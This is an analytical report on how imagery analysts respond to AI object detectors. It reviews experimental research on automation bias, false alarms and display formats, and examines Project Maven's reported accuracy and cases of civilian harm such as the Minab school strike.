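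A box shows the user where to look, so she can judge the object herself. Dixon's alarm gave only a verdict, and to check it a student had to work out the reading from scratch while also steering the ball. An analyst needs only one look to check a pontoon marked as a ship, as with a boxed L. The crane is more like the dial, because within the box it looks more like a ship, and she has to open old images or a chart to find out that it isn't one.

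The Sandia team's second task was closer to this. Participants searched photographs for hyperboloid cooling towers, the wide, waisted kind found at many power stations, among chimneys, windmills and plumes of steam. The boxes were right 80 per cent of the time. Correct boxes helped both online novices and a small group of nuclear fuel specialists from Sandia. Wrong boxes made the novices less accurate than they were with no boxes, but did not measurably reduce the specialists' accuracy. The project's final report, *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, adds that novices depended on the aid more than specialists did on the hardest images.

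The experiment included so few specialists that it could easily have missed a modest effect. It also doesn't settle what counts as expertise. An analyst who has studied ships for ten years is an expert on hulls, but in her first week on Halvik she is a novice about its cranes, and recognizing this error takes local knowledge. Gastelum and colleagues make a similar point about safeguards inspectors, who may decide more like novices when they meet unfamiliar equipment.

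### Fewer errors, caught less often

In the letter task, participants caught fewer of the aid's errors as the aid became more accurate. They also answered faster, which suggests that they searched less. They did worst when the aid left a T unmarked, because they then had to search the whole image themselves. They often missed more than half of these targets.

A better detector can still leave fewer errors overall, even if analysts catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose one detector is wrong on 20 per cent of images and analysts catch 80 per cent of its errors, so 4 per cent of images end up wrong. If a better detector is wrong on 5 per cent and analysts catch only half of its errors, 2.5 per cent end up wrong. But each error the better detector makes is more likely to get past analysts, and those errors may be the plausible ones, such as the crane.

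The Sandia team recommends lower alert thresholds, on the grounds that people can dismiss a false box more easily than they can find a missed target. Dixon and colleagues conclude the opposite, that false alarms do more harm than misses. Each conclusion fits the experiment behind it. Sandia's participants had one task and could usually reject a false box at a glance, while Dixon's students had two tasks and a dial that took effort to read.

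The consequences of errors also differ. Missing a sign of undeclared nuclear activity could be very serious, and the Sandia team expects a colleague to review whatever an inspector flags. A low threshold makes sense for imagery analysts if they can reject most false alerts as quickly as the pontoons, but not if most require searching the archive.

### Where the boxes draw the eye

In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, Deza, Surana and Eckstein used a working detector instead of staged errors. They asked 120 people to find armed figures in computer-generated outdoor scenes. Each scene had 20 figures, up to three of them armed. The detector drew red boxes around figures it classed as armed and blue boxes around the rest. Everyone did two 20-minute sessions, with the detector on in both, one or neither, so that the researchers could separate the detector's effect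 from the effect of practice.

People wrongly marked fewer unarmed figures when the detector was on. Their sensitivity was also higher:

| | d′ without the detector | d′ with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger observers | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| Weaker observers | 2.42 | 2.62 |
| Detector alone | – | 2.78 |

When the researchers compared only second sessions, to account for practice, they found no significant difference in sensitivity (d′), so the gain in sensitivity is less certain than the fall in false alarms.

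The weaker observers did worse with the detector's help than the detector did alone. Their published sensitivity and criterion imply that they found roughly 73 per cent of the armed figures with the boxes on screen, against about 79 per cent for the detector, so they must have rejected some correct red boxes. Part of this shortfall arises because the researchers put people in this group for finding fewer targets than the detector in their first session. But with the detector on, the weaker observers also spent less time on each image than the stronger group, about 9 seconds against 14, so they evidently hurried without fully trusting the boxes.

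The eye tracker showed that the boxes brought people's gaze to a target sooner, typically by the third place they looked, but did not significantly reduce the number of targets they never looked at. The detector's errors were easier to deal with than many in satellite imagery. It sometimes labeled an unarmed person as armed, but every box contained a person, never something like a shadow or a crane.

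Boxes and arrows can also draw attention away from things they do not mark. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens had 16 military personnel pilot a drone and look for camouflaged targets. The display cued some of the targets, and the cues were correct either all of the time or 75 per cent of the time. In a dissertation on the same problem, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), Yeh found that cues helped people detect expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones. People noticed an unexpected target near a cued object more often when the cues were only partly reliable.

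At Halvik, a false detection on the crane could keep the analyst looking at the quay and away from an army convoy that the detector missed on the road behind the silos. An analyst who has some doubts about the detector might be more likely to see the convoy. False positives could help by raising such doubts, but they are an inefficient way to do it.

### When almost nothing is a target

People also become reluctant to say "target" when targets are rare, with or without a detector. In *Characterizing Human Performance*, another Sandia project, Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021) gave each participant 1,000 images in the T and L task, which took about two hours. The T appeared in 500, 100 or 10 of the images, or only in the last one. Detection varied with rarity much as the researchers had expected. They cite academic experiments in which targets appeared in as few as 0.078 per cent of trials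 and people found fewer than 27 per cent of the targets.

In signal detection terms, a higher criterion can produce most of this loss even if the person sees as well as before. The best criterion rises as targets become rarer, because the ratio of look-alikes to targets grows. Someone who has looked at 999 empty images has good reason to expect the next one to be empty too.

The same team then ran a task closer to guard duty. Participants watched short videos from an alarmed fence and decided whether an intruder or something harmless, such as a bird or the weather, had set off the alarm. The team wanted security professionals but could recruit only 12 people from Sandia's general staff, and the intruders were too easy to spot. Even so, participants were more inclined to answer "no threat" when attacks were rarer, as they had been in the laboratory task.

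A detector can reduce this problem or make it worse. It collects likely targets in a queue, where real targets are much more common than in the raw imagery, so the analyst has more reason to expect one. But targets become even rarer in the ground it leaves unmarked. If she spot-checks that ground, she will almost always find nothing and may soon stop looking. If the queue is full of decoys, she may also pay less attention to the alerts, because each harmless object she rejects is further evidence that the next will be harmless.

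### Following wrong advice about aircraft

Most participants in the studies so far could judge an aid by its record. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, who instead had a description of the adviser and a few seconds to decide. They saw a partly obscured aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and used the shape of its wings and tail to say whether it was their own side's or the enemy's. They then received an opinion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

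Respondents changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With an AI adviser, the predicted rate was 20 per cent among people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those in the middle of the range, and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Harder images raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. Respondents who had got every practice image right changed their answers about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

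These are rates of switching, whether or not the advice was correct, so a lower rate isn't necessarily better. A more useful measure is the share of AI-prompted changes that corrected a mistake. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about half to nearly 70 per cent with greater knowledge of AI. The task was also very hard for the public. Respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than chance, and people who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice.

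Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On easier images, where respondents could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the comparison group.

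The researchers credit the cadets' military education and familiarity with AI, which may be right, but the experiment can't confirm it. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the other group's 52 per cent. Their advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the groups also differed in country and in the year they took the survey. Neither group switched significantly more often for an AI adviser than for a human one, so some of this "automation bias" may be ordinary willingness to take advice.

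The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser that had "undergone extensive testing" as for one still in testing, while the matched public sample barely distinguished between them. This is encouraging for imagery analysts, because people with some training may adjust their trust in a detector if they know how well it has done in tests.

The paper also reports that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and describes this as aversion to algorithms. The figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard correct advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected it. The 236 cadets each had five easy images, and four of the nine versions of the task had AI advice, so there would be about 524 such trials whether or not the advice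 agreed with the first answer, close to the 516 in the analysis. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

### How one analyst comes to do both

Suppose the Halvik detector marks the three pontoons and the crane as ships every morning. The analyst can see that the pontoons aren't ships, so by Friday she has counted fifteen errors. She starts to doubt alerts from the port, including true ones, and is slower to open them. The crane looks like a ship and the archive takes ten minutes to search, so she accepts the detection and includes the false ship in her report. She never learns that it was wrong, so it doesn't lower her trust in the detector.

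Researchers have suggested parts of this explanation. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* notes that people may depend on an aid differently according to how obvious its errors are. Dixon and colleagues think that false alarms may lower trust in an alarm as a whole because people notice them at once but can overlook misses. Neither tested the explanation directly by comparing implausible false positives with plausible ones in imagery.

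Time pressure and a second task make analysts more likely to accept or dismiss an alert without checking it, because busy people drop checking first. They then rely on what they expect, so they tend to accept the next alert from a site if its alerts are usually right and put it off if they are usually wrong. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents had no record of the adviser's errors, and they took its advice more often when the image was hard. Dixon's students heard 32 false alarms and became slow to respond. Both results fit this account, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. Analysts are even more likely to dismiss alerts when targets are rare.

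Experience helps an analyst most when it lets her check a detection independently. Sandia's specialists knew what a cooling tower looked like, and Deza's stronger observers could see a weapon for themselves. General knowledge of AI protects her less, because she may know that detectors make mistakes and still not recognize that the flagged object is a crane.

Air defence crews have made errors both by relying too heavily on automated systems and by overruling them. Horowitz and Kahn point to two accidents with Patriot missile batteries that killed three people in 2003. They say that automated identification failed and that crews were used to leaving the system on automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite error aboard the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian,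 but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

### From the laboratory to the analyst's desk

None of these experiments tested working imagery analysts on their own sites with their own detector. The direction of the effects probably carries over to that setting better than their size does. Students, online workers, soldiers and nuclear specialists all did better with correct cues, and the two groups with relevant training, Sandia's specialists and the cadets, were harder to mislead. Training seems less likely to prevent the cry-wolf effect, because a trained analyst still has to decide which alerts to open first and would be right to leave the least reliable ones until last.

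Targets were also far too common in the laboratory studies. Dixon's dial failed in half of the trials, and more than 60 per cent of Deza's scenes were meant to contain at least one armed figure. Participants therefore had little reason to get into the habit of answering "nothing here". An analyst searching a large area would probably be considerably more inclined to give that answer.

A real detector's errors could be easier for the analyst to learn than staged ones because they repeat. The detector marks the same crane as a ship whenever the boom is down. After she has checked it once, she can distrust "ship" at that berth and still trust it in the open harbour. The Sandia team chose which images its aid would get wrong, so participants could learn little from one error about the next. Dixon's students could only become more or less suspicious of every alarm.

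To do this, an analyst has to find out when she was wrong. In Dixon's experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial. An analyst may wait weeks for another source to confirm a judgement, and for many alerts she never gets confirmation. If she dismisses an alert for a real ship at Halvik and the ship sails, her records wrongly count the alert as another false one from that port.

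## What is reported from military use

Project Maven has put detections in front of military users since 2017, so it is the obvious place to look for these errors outside the laboratory, but little about it is public. Its budget is classified, and reporters have tried for years to get its documents through freedom of information requests without success, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). Much of what outsiders know comes from the 2026 book *Project Maven*, for which Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson conducted hundreds of interviews. Kraus, whose article is a review of the book, praises its neutrality but suggests that officials may sometimes have given Manson a curated view.

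### From a white dot to a targeting system

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until late 2021, wanted to use AI on drone video. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a chosen object appeared. The demonstration impressed the deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017 and wanted it in use by the end of the year.

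The first deployment, in Somalia, met the deadline, but special operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles, and during one live raid it marked someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus's summary of the book.

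Maven still spread, reaching more than 60 sites in 2018. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing whether Palantir's display, now called Maven Smart System, could help with targeting, and developers started training models on satellite images. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used Maven to pass the Ukrainians the approximate locations of possible targets, as many as 267 in one day. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that the system become a permanent item in its budget. CSIS estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

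### The accuracy figures and where they come from

Two sets of figures describe how often the detectors were right:

| Figure | Date | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of detections wrong | Late 2017 or 2018, Somalia | Manson's book, as Kraus summarises it | Precision below 50% |
| About 60% of objects identified correctly, against 84% for human analysts | 2024 or earlier | Pentagon data, through a 2024 Bloomberg report | Unclear |
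| Below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility | 2024 or earlier | The same | Unclear |

The Somalia figure's meaning is fairly clear, but it rests on one author's interviews. The second set of figures carries more weight because it began as official data, but it has been relayed several times since. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), which Air Force Times also carried, quotes it from Bloomberg's report.

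If Maven and the analysts took the same test, Maven made two and a half times as many errors, but the published figures do not separate misses from false detections. The figures of "more than half wrong" in Somalia and "60 per cent correct" a few years later may measure different things on different images, so the change is not evidence of progress.

The fall below 30 per cent is easier to believe because it fits other evidence. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, concludes from it that AI is context-specific, and the Air Force's experimental missile detector also did much worse with an unfamiliar sensor and viewing angle. Livingstone also quotes a Ukrainian drone developer, Matviyuk, who says that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His estimate concerns missed targets in Ukraine, so it is only weak evidence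 about Maven's false positives.

CSIS says that Maven Smart System's performance has risen dramatically since an assessment of exercises held in 2023 and 2024. That assessment measured how many people the work required. It found that about 20 people using the software matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. A team could reach that speed because its detections were accurate, because the software put all its data in one place, or because it checked less. CSIS gives no newer figure for how often the detectors are right, so its claim of improvement does not replace the 60 per cent figure.

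### Accepting a detection

In Maven Smart System, a computer-vision model finds a possible target in satellite imagery or drone video, and the display draws a yellow box around it. A person then reviews and validates the label, a step that CSIS describes as quick and straightforward. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user can select the object, see which aircraft or weapons are near enough to strike it, compare them by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike, all in the same program. Staff previously had to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

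In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson describes the main display as a kind of Google Earth for war. White dots on a map carry details such as elevation, coordinates, what the object is and whether it is friendly. An analyst who sees these details might reasonably assume that somebody has already checked them.

One officer described working through the detections to Manson as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus cites this as a sign that people may play a smaller part in targeting even when a person formally approves each step. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, told her that all of this would eventually be automated.

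The account does not show whether the officer was careless. Accepting the boxes quickly would have been sensible if 98 of every 100 marked real tanks on open ground, but dangerous if 40 of them were wrong. We would need to know how many wrong detections he accepted and how long he looked at each. An officer who had grown used to a good detector could also be fast, right nearly every time, and poor at spotting the detector's rare mistakes, like the participants in Sandia's letter task.

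The argument for the system is that analysts who can accept easy detections quickly have more time for hard ones. Cukor said in March 2026 that before such software, analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. He presumably rounded these figures for effect, but if they were right and software halved the gathering time, an analyst would have about seventeen times as much time for analysis. CSIS makes the same argument in more measured terms, saying that the system lets analysts direct their attention where it matters most.

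Commanders decide whether analysts get that time, and can also use the time saved to ask for more targets. During the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the system's help, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US official Steven Feldstein says the military has used such systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. CSIS also says the system can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. That may be true, but the figures it gives cover speed, staffing and use, not rigour.

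### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, reports that most US surveillance was pointed at the compound, but that Maven detected a vehicle 300 metres away that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle.

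A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Helicopters hit the vehicle, killing both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but has never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only with Manson's book.

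The detector found a real vehicle. If the software labelled it "vehicle", the detection was a true positive and, if Barakat's account is right, the mistake was in judging the vehicle's significance. If the software labelled it an *enemy* vehicle, the detection was a false positive. Shabibi describes Maven as able to recognise enemy personnel and vehicles, which fits either label.

The surroundings may have made the error worse, because a vehicle moving at night close to a raid on the most wanted man in the region would look suspicious to almost anyone. The vehicle's history might have cleared the occupants, for example if video had shown it leaving an olive press. Public accounts do not establish whether such video existed, how long anyone watched the vehicle, or what else the commander knew.

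The Barisha raid also complicates the usual case for better detectors. If Maven had missed the vehicle, as the human observers did, the vehicle might have driven on. A detector with higher recall finds more real objects that somebody has to interpret, and during a raid that person may have only seconds. The same ability also let Maven find the man in the bushes, whom the troops presumably wanted to know about.

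People can also make this kind of mistake without a detector. In August 2021, the US military misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike. Maven was not involved. A member of the Maven team later argued that the ten would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. He may be right, but correctly labelling a car and several people would not have shown whether the driver was an attacker.

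### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's investigation also compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived, in December 2017, with the two years after. The counts come from Airwars, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a blog's summary of the Intercept article, lists them:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
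|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, a change small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

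The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. This removed the requirement that commanders be nearly certain they would not harm civilians. The looser rules could explain both the increase in strikes and the increase in deaths per strike. The new rules took effect nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes some strikes made under them.

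The troops in Somalia also disconnected Maven's first software, so the detectors cannot have influenced anything during part of the "after" period. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that, because the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI, it is nearly impossible to draw significant conclusions about its role. The investigation's narrower claim, that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm, still holds. The figures are not good evidence that Maven increased the harm either.

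The death counts are disputed. In early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, according to The Intercept (2020). Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* later put the number confirmed by US forces at five and its own estimate at 91 to 167 for the whole campaign since 2007. That estimate includes only deaths that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars rates the reporting as at least fair. The two minimum counts in the table total 104 for just four years, more than the low estimate of 91 for the whole campaign, probably because they include reports that the stricter estimate leaves out.

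None of this identifies a wrong detection, so the Somalia data cannot show whether the 79 deaths resulted from false positives, misreadings of what a detection meant, or something else. In *Maven's dawn*, the version of the investigation that Airwars published, Shabibi reports that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms also remains classified.

The military itself may sometimes not know whether AI helped identify a strike's targets. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) reports on US strikes in Iraq in February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Weeks after the strikes, a senior US official spoke proudly of AI's help in identifying the targets. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, later said it "did not know" whether it had used AI for this. Later investigations cannot count the false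 detections that contributed to a strike if nobody records which detections were used.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

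*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published in March, attributes the strike to human error, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said that the compound had probably been on a target list that analysts had built up over decades, and that people had failed to notice changes in satellite images or to record public information about the school. Many critics had immediately blamed AI, but Albergotti wrote that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since comparing old and new images or searching the internet could have exposed it. According to his sources, reviewers who noticed anything odd would normally have asked for a computer vision comparison of the images, but it was unclear whether anyone had.

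A fuller account came in September from the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They described an accumulation of smaller failures:

- Builders had finished the walls and entrances that separated the school from the base by 2017. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.
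- An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged them, but in a system with no connection to the main database used for targeting.
- Planners entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing such lists from hours to minutes.
- The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. No such team reviewed the site.

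The officials also said some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. These staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials did not know why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The two accounts agree that the record was outdated and differ mainly over how much the software contributed. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry, so their account deserves more weight, though they too were anonymous and described a report that outsiders cannot read. Both accounts could be true, since some people could have let the record go out of date and others could have failed to check it because they thought the software would.

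Reports conflict on what the language model inside Maven did. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Either way, the Guard Corps label on the Minab site predated the war by years.

Minab is best described as a case of missing human context, namely the history and present function of the site. These accounts do not describe a detector marking something that was not there, since the compound was real and the record of it had once been correct. An analyst had found the missing context seven years earlier. The equivalent at Halvik would be a colleague's note that the "ship" was a crane, saved in a program that nobody who handled the alert ever opened.

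The staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was current, but it seems nobody had built a function to give that warning. According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already caught some anomalies. The number it misses matters at least as much as the number it catches, because staff who know about the function now have a better reason to trust intelligence that it hasn't flagged.

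A slower review might not have prevented the strike on the school. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report from June that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery in which the school did not appear. A reviewer with a whole day to study that imagery could also have approved the target. But imagery of that age would date from about 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the commercial images that show the walls and pitch by 2018. The officials' imagery may have been older than reported, or it may have shown the building but nothing they recognised as a sign of a school. Bloomberg's sources were also unsure whether a civilian-protection review would have raised concerns.

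The Pentagon has not published its findings. By September, officials were saying the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release, though the House version would require release only to the House Armed Services Committee. ABNA's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*, an Iranian news agency's summary of O'Connor's November article, says the Pentagon had still not announced the results about nine months into the war. United Nations investigators have found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said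 the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

Display designers would learn most from the parts of the unreleased report that cover which images the reviewers opened, whether Maven showed them the age of the site's classification, and whether anyone asked for a comparison with newer imagery. A clearer display or better training might help if the date was on the screen and people ignored it, but if the date was not shown, the reviewers had no cue to question the record.

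## Ways of drawing detections and confidence on the image

Maven Smart System marks detections with a yellow box. The software could also outline the object, cover it with colour, mark it with a dot, describe it in a sentence or brighten it in proportion to its confidence score. The format affects where the analyst looks and how convincing a false positive seems.

At Halvik, suppose the detector scores the crane at 0.88, most of the fishing boats at about 0.7 and the three pontoons at about 0.55. The crane would look different in each format:

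| Format | What it draws the eye to | What it hides | How the crane looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | The area inside the frame | The score | The same as a real ship in a box |
| Outline or filled mask | The object's shape | Surface detail, if filled | A long, hull-like shape without its rails |
| Heat map | The warmest patch | Edges and small objects under the colour | A hot spot beside the quay |
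| Text beside the image | The sentence, away from the image | The exact position | "Large ship at the quay" |
| Number | The figure | The reason for the score | 0.88, higher than the real boats |
| Graded highlight | The highest score | Real objects with low scores | The brightest object in the port |

A filled mask could be worse than a box here because it follows the outline that misled the detector and separates the crane from its rails, while a loose box includes some of the quay. Tight boxes can make small objects harder to recognise. In a satellite image, lines right against a car crowd the few pixels an analyst needs to identify it. Leaving a gap around the object should help, and so should a keyboard key that hides the marks.

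### Marks on the image and marks beside it

Gastelum (2020) describes a Sandia experiment in which participants searched for a perfect T among Ls under six conditions. In three of them, the aid appeared on the image as a box, a heat map or a segmentation mask, which covers the pixels of the supposed target. In two, it appeared beside the image as a histogram or as text such as "The target is in the top left quadrant". The sixth had no aid. The researchers combined the formats with seven kinds of output: a correct mark, a correct report of no T, a missed T, two versions of a false mark, and two versions of a false mark together with a missed T.

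Aids on the image mostly improved accuracy and speed more than aids beside it. This is unsurprising, because someone who reads "top left quadrant" has to look away, look back and still search a quarter of the image. Averaged over the formats, participants took these times when they answered correctly:

| Image | Output | Seconds without an aid | Seconds with an aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a T | Marks the T | 4.3 | Under 2.9 |
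| Contains a T | Misses the T and marks something else | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| No T | Marks something | 5.85 | 6.2 |
| No T | Finds nothing | 5.85 | 6.0 |

A false mark slowed participants by about a third of a second when there was no T, and by 0.6 seconds when it drew them away from a real one. An analyst could tolerate such delays many times an hour. But *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, a later article from the project, points out that participants could verify any output by looking carefully. The analyst cannot verify the crane detection just by looking carefully at the crane. The experiment therefore supports putting the mark on the image, but does not show which format would help her reject the crane.

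Text had the advantage that it could show when the model had found no target. The other four aids drew no mark in that case, so a correct finding of nothing looked the same as having no aid. A line such as "harbour searched, no ship above 0.5, cloud over the east end" would let the Halvik analyst distinguish an empty berth from one obscured by cloud.

### Misplaced boxes and extra boxes

Developers put much effort into fitting boxes closely to objects. De Witte (2023), in *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, tested whether a close fit matters to the people who use the boxes. Each online participant counted the sea creatures in ten photographs from a set of 30, then answered 12 questions about their trust in the system. About 36 people used each of seven versions of the marks. Some versions had boxes or small red dots in the right places. In others,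 de Witte shifted the marks until a box would overlap the correct one by only half, added a false box for every true one, or removed half of the boxes.

| Marks | Average counting error | Seconds per image | Trust, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 18.6 | – |
| Accurate boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 | 64 |
| Shifted boxes | 1.3 | 29.7 | 63 |
| Accurate dots | 0.7 | 15.8 | 58 |
| Shifted dots | 1.5 | 18.5 | 64 |
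| Accurate boxes plus as many false ones | 2.5 | 21.9 | 29 |
| Half of the boxes missing | 2.2 | 17.9 | 24 |

Shifted boxes slowed people down by about 12 seconds an image, but did not make their counts significantly worse or lower their trust, whereas false and missing boxes worsened counts and lowered trust. Under the usual half-overlap rule, the shifted boxes would be on the border between correct and wrong. A buyer who wants to help analysts should therefore care more about false and missing boxes than about a tighter fit, except in targeting, where a few metres can matter.

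Like Sandia's participants, de Witte's counted better with boxes than without them, even when half the boxes were false. But de Witte placed the false boxes at random, so many probably landed on obviously empty water. They were more like the pontoons than the crane. The false boxes more than halved trust within ten images, which fits the idea that people judge a detector mainly by the errors they can see.

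Dots gave the lowest counting error, half that of accurate boxes. De Witte attributes the difference to overlapping boxes around crowded objects, which form extra rectangles that people may count. The same could happen with trucks parked side by side in the Halvik yard. But de Witte's dots were 9 pixels wide and would cover more than half of a car at 30 centimetres per pixel. On satellite images, the dots would need to sit beside the object or shrink as the analyst zooms in.

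### Highlighting that fades with confidence

A box reduces a graded confidence score to a yes or no. With a threshold of 0.5, an object scoring 0.51 gets the same box as one scoring 0.99, and an object scoring 0.49 gets none. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, note that experts typically reject this "hard highlighting". They propose soft highlighting, which makes a region stand out more as the classifier's confidence in it rises. They report that people searched better with soft highlighting than with hard highlighting in tests on artificial displays and natural images, including a satellite-image task.

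One likely reason is that graded highlighting reduces the effect of a miss. A real ship that scores 0.45 is still faintly highlighted, so an analyst may notice it. Low-scoring false positives also attract less attention because they are fainter, as the pontoons at Halvik would be.

Graded highlighting makes detections more prominent the higher the model's confidence, so high-confidence errors stand out more than low-confidence ones. A context-blind false positive can easily have high confidence, because nothing in the tile counted against it.

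It would be safer to create the contrast by varying the brightness of the mark and leaving the image unchanged. Software that darkens every area with a low ship score also darkens the crane rails, the silos and the road, where the analyst would look for evidence against the detection.

### Showing the score

The simplest way to show confidence is to print it. *Evaluating the Impact of Algorithm Confidence Ratings on Human Decision Making*, by Jones, Trumbo and colleagues, reports another Sandia visual search experiment, which compared models that gave appropriate, random, inflated, understated or no confidence values. Random values probably harmed participants' performance. Appropriate, inflated and understated values were probably better than none at keeping accuracy up over time, but participants given appropriate values did no better than those given inflated or understated ones.

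This makes sense if people mainly compare scores with each other, rather than reading 0.9 as "right nine times in ten". If an overconfident model gives 0.95 to its better detections and 0.85 to its worse ones, the user can still tell which to check first. Random scores don't provide that order. Displayed confidence can therefore help people reject errors when wrong detections tend to score lower than correct ones, even if all the scores are too high.

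Calibration matters more once an analyst uses confidence scores to decide which detections to skip. In the earlier example, 60 of the 150 alerts were false, but an analyst who read their average score of 0.9 as a probability would have expected only 15 false alerts.

Ranking detections by confidence can also fail in particular places. The analyst can learn to discount the scores if the detector is overconfident about everything by the same amount. But if it is overconfident only at quays, the crane ranks above the fishing boats, and she may spend her time checking the boats instead.

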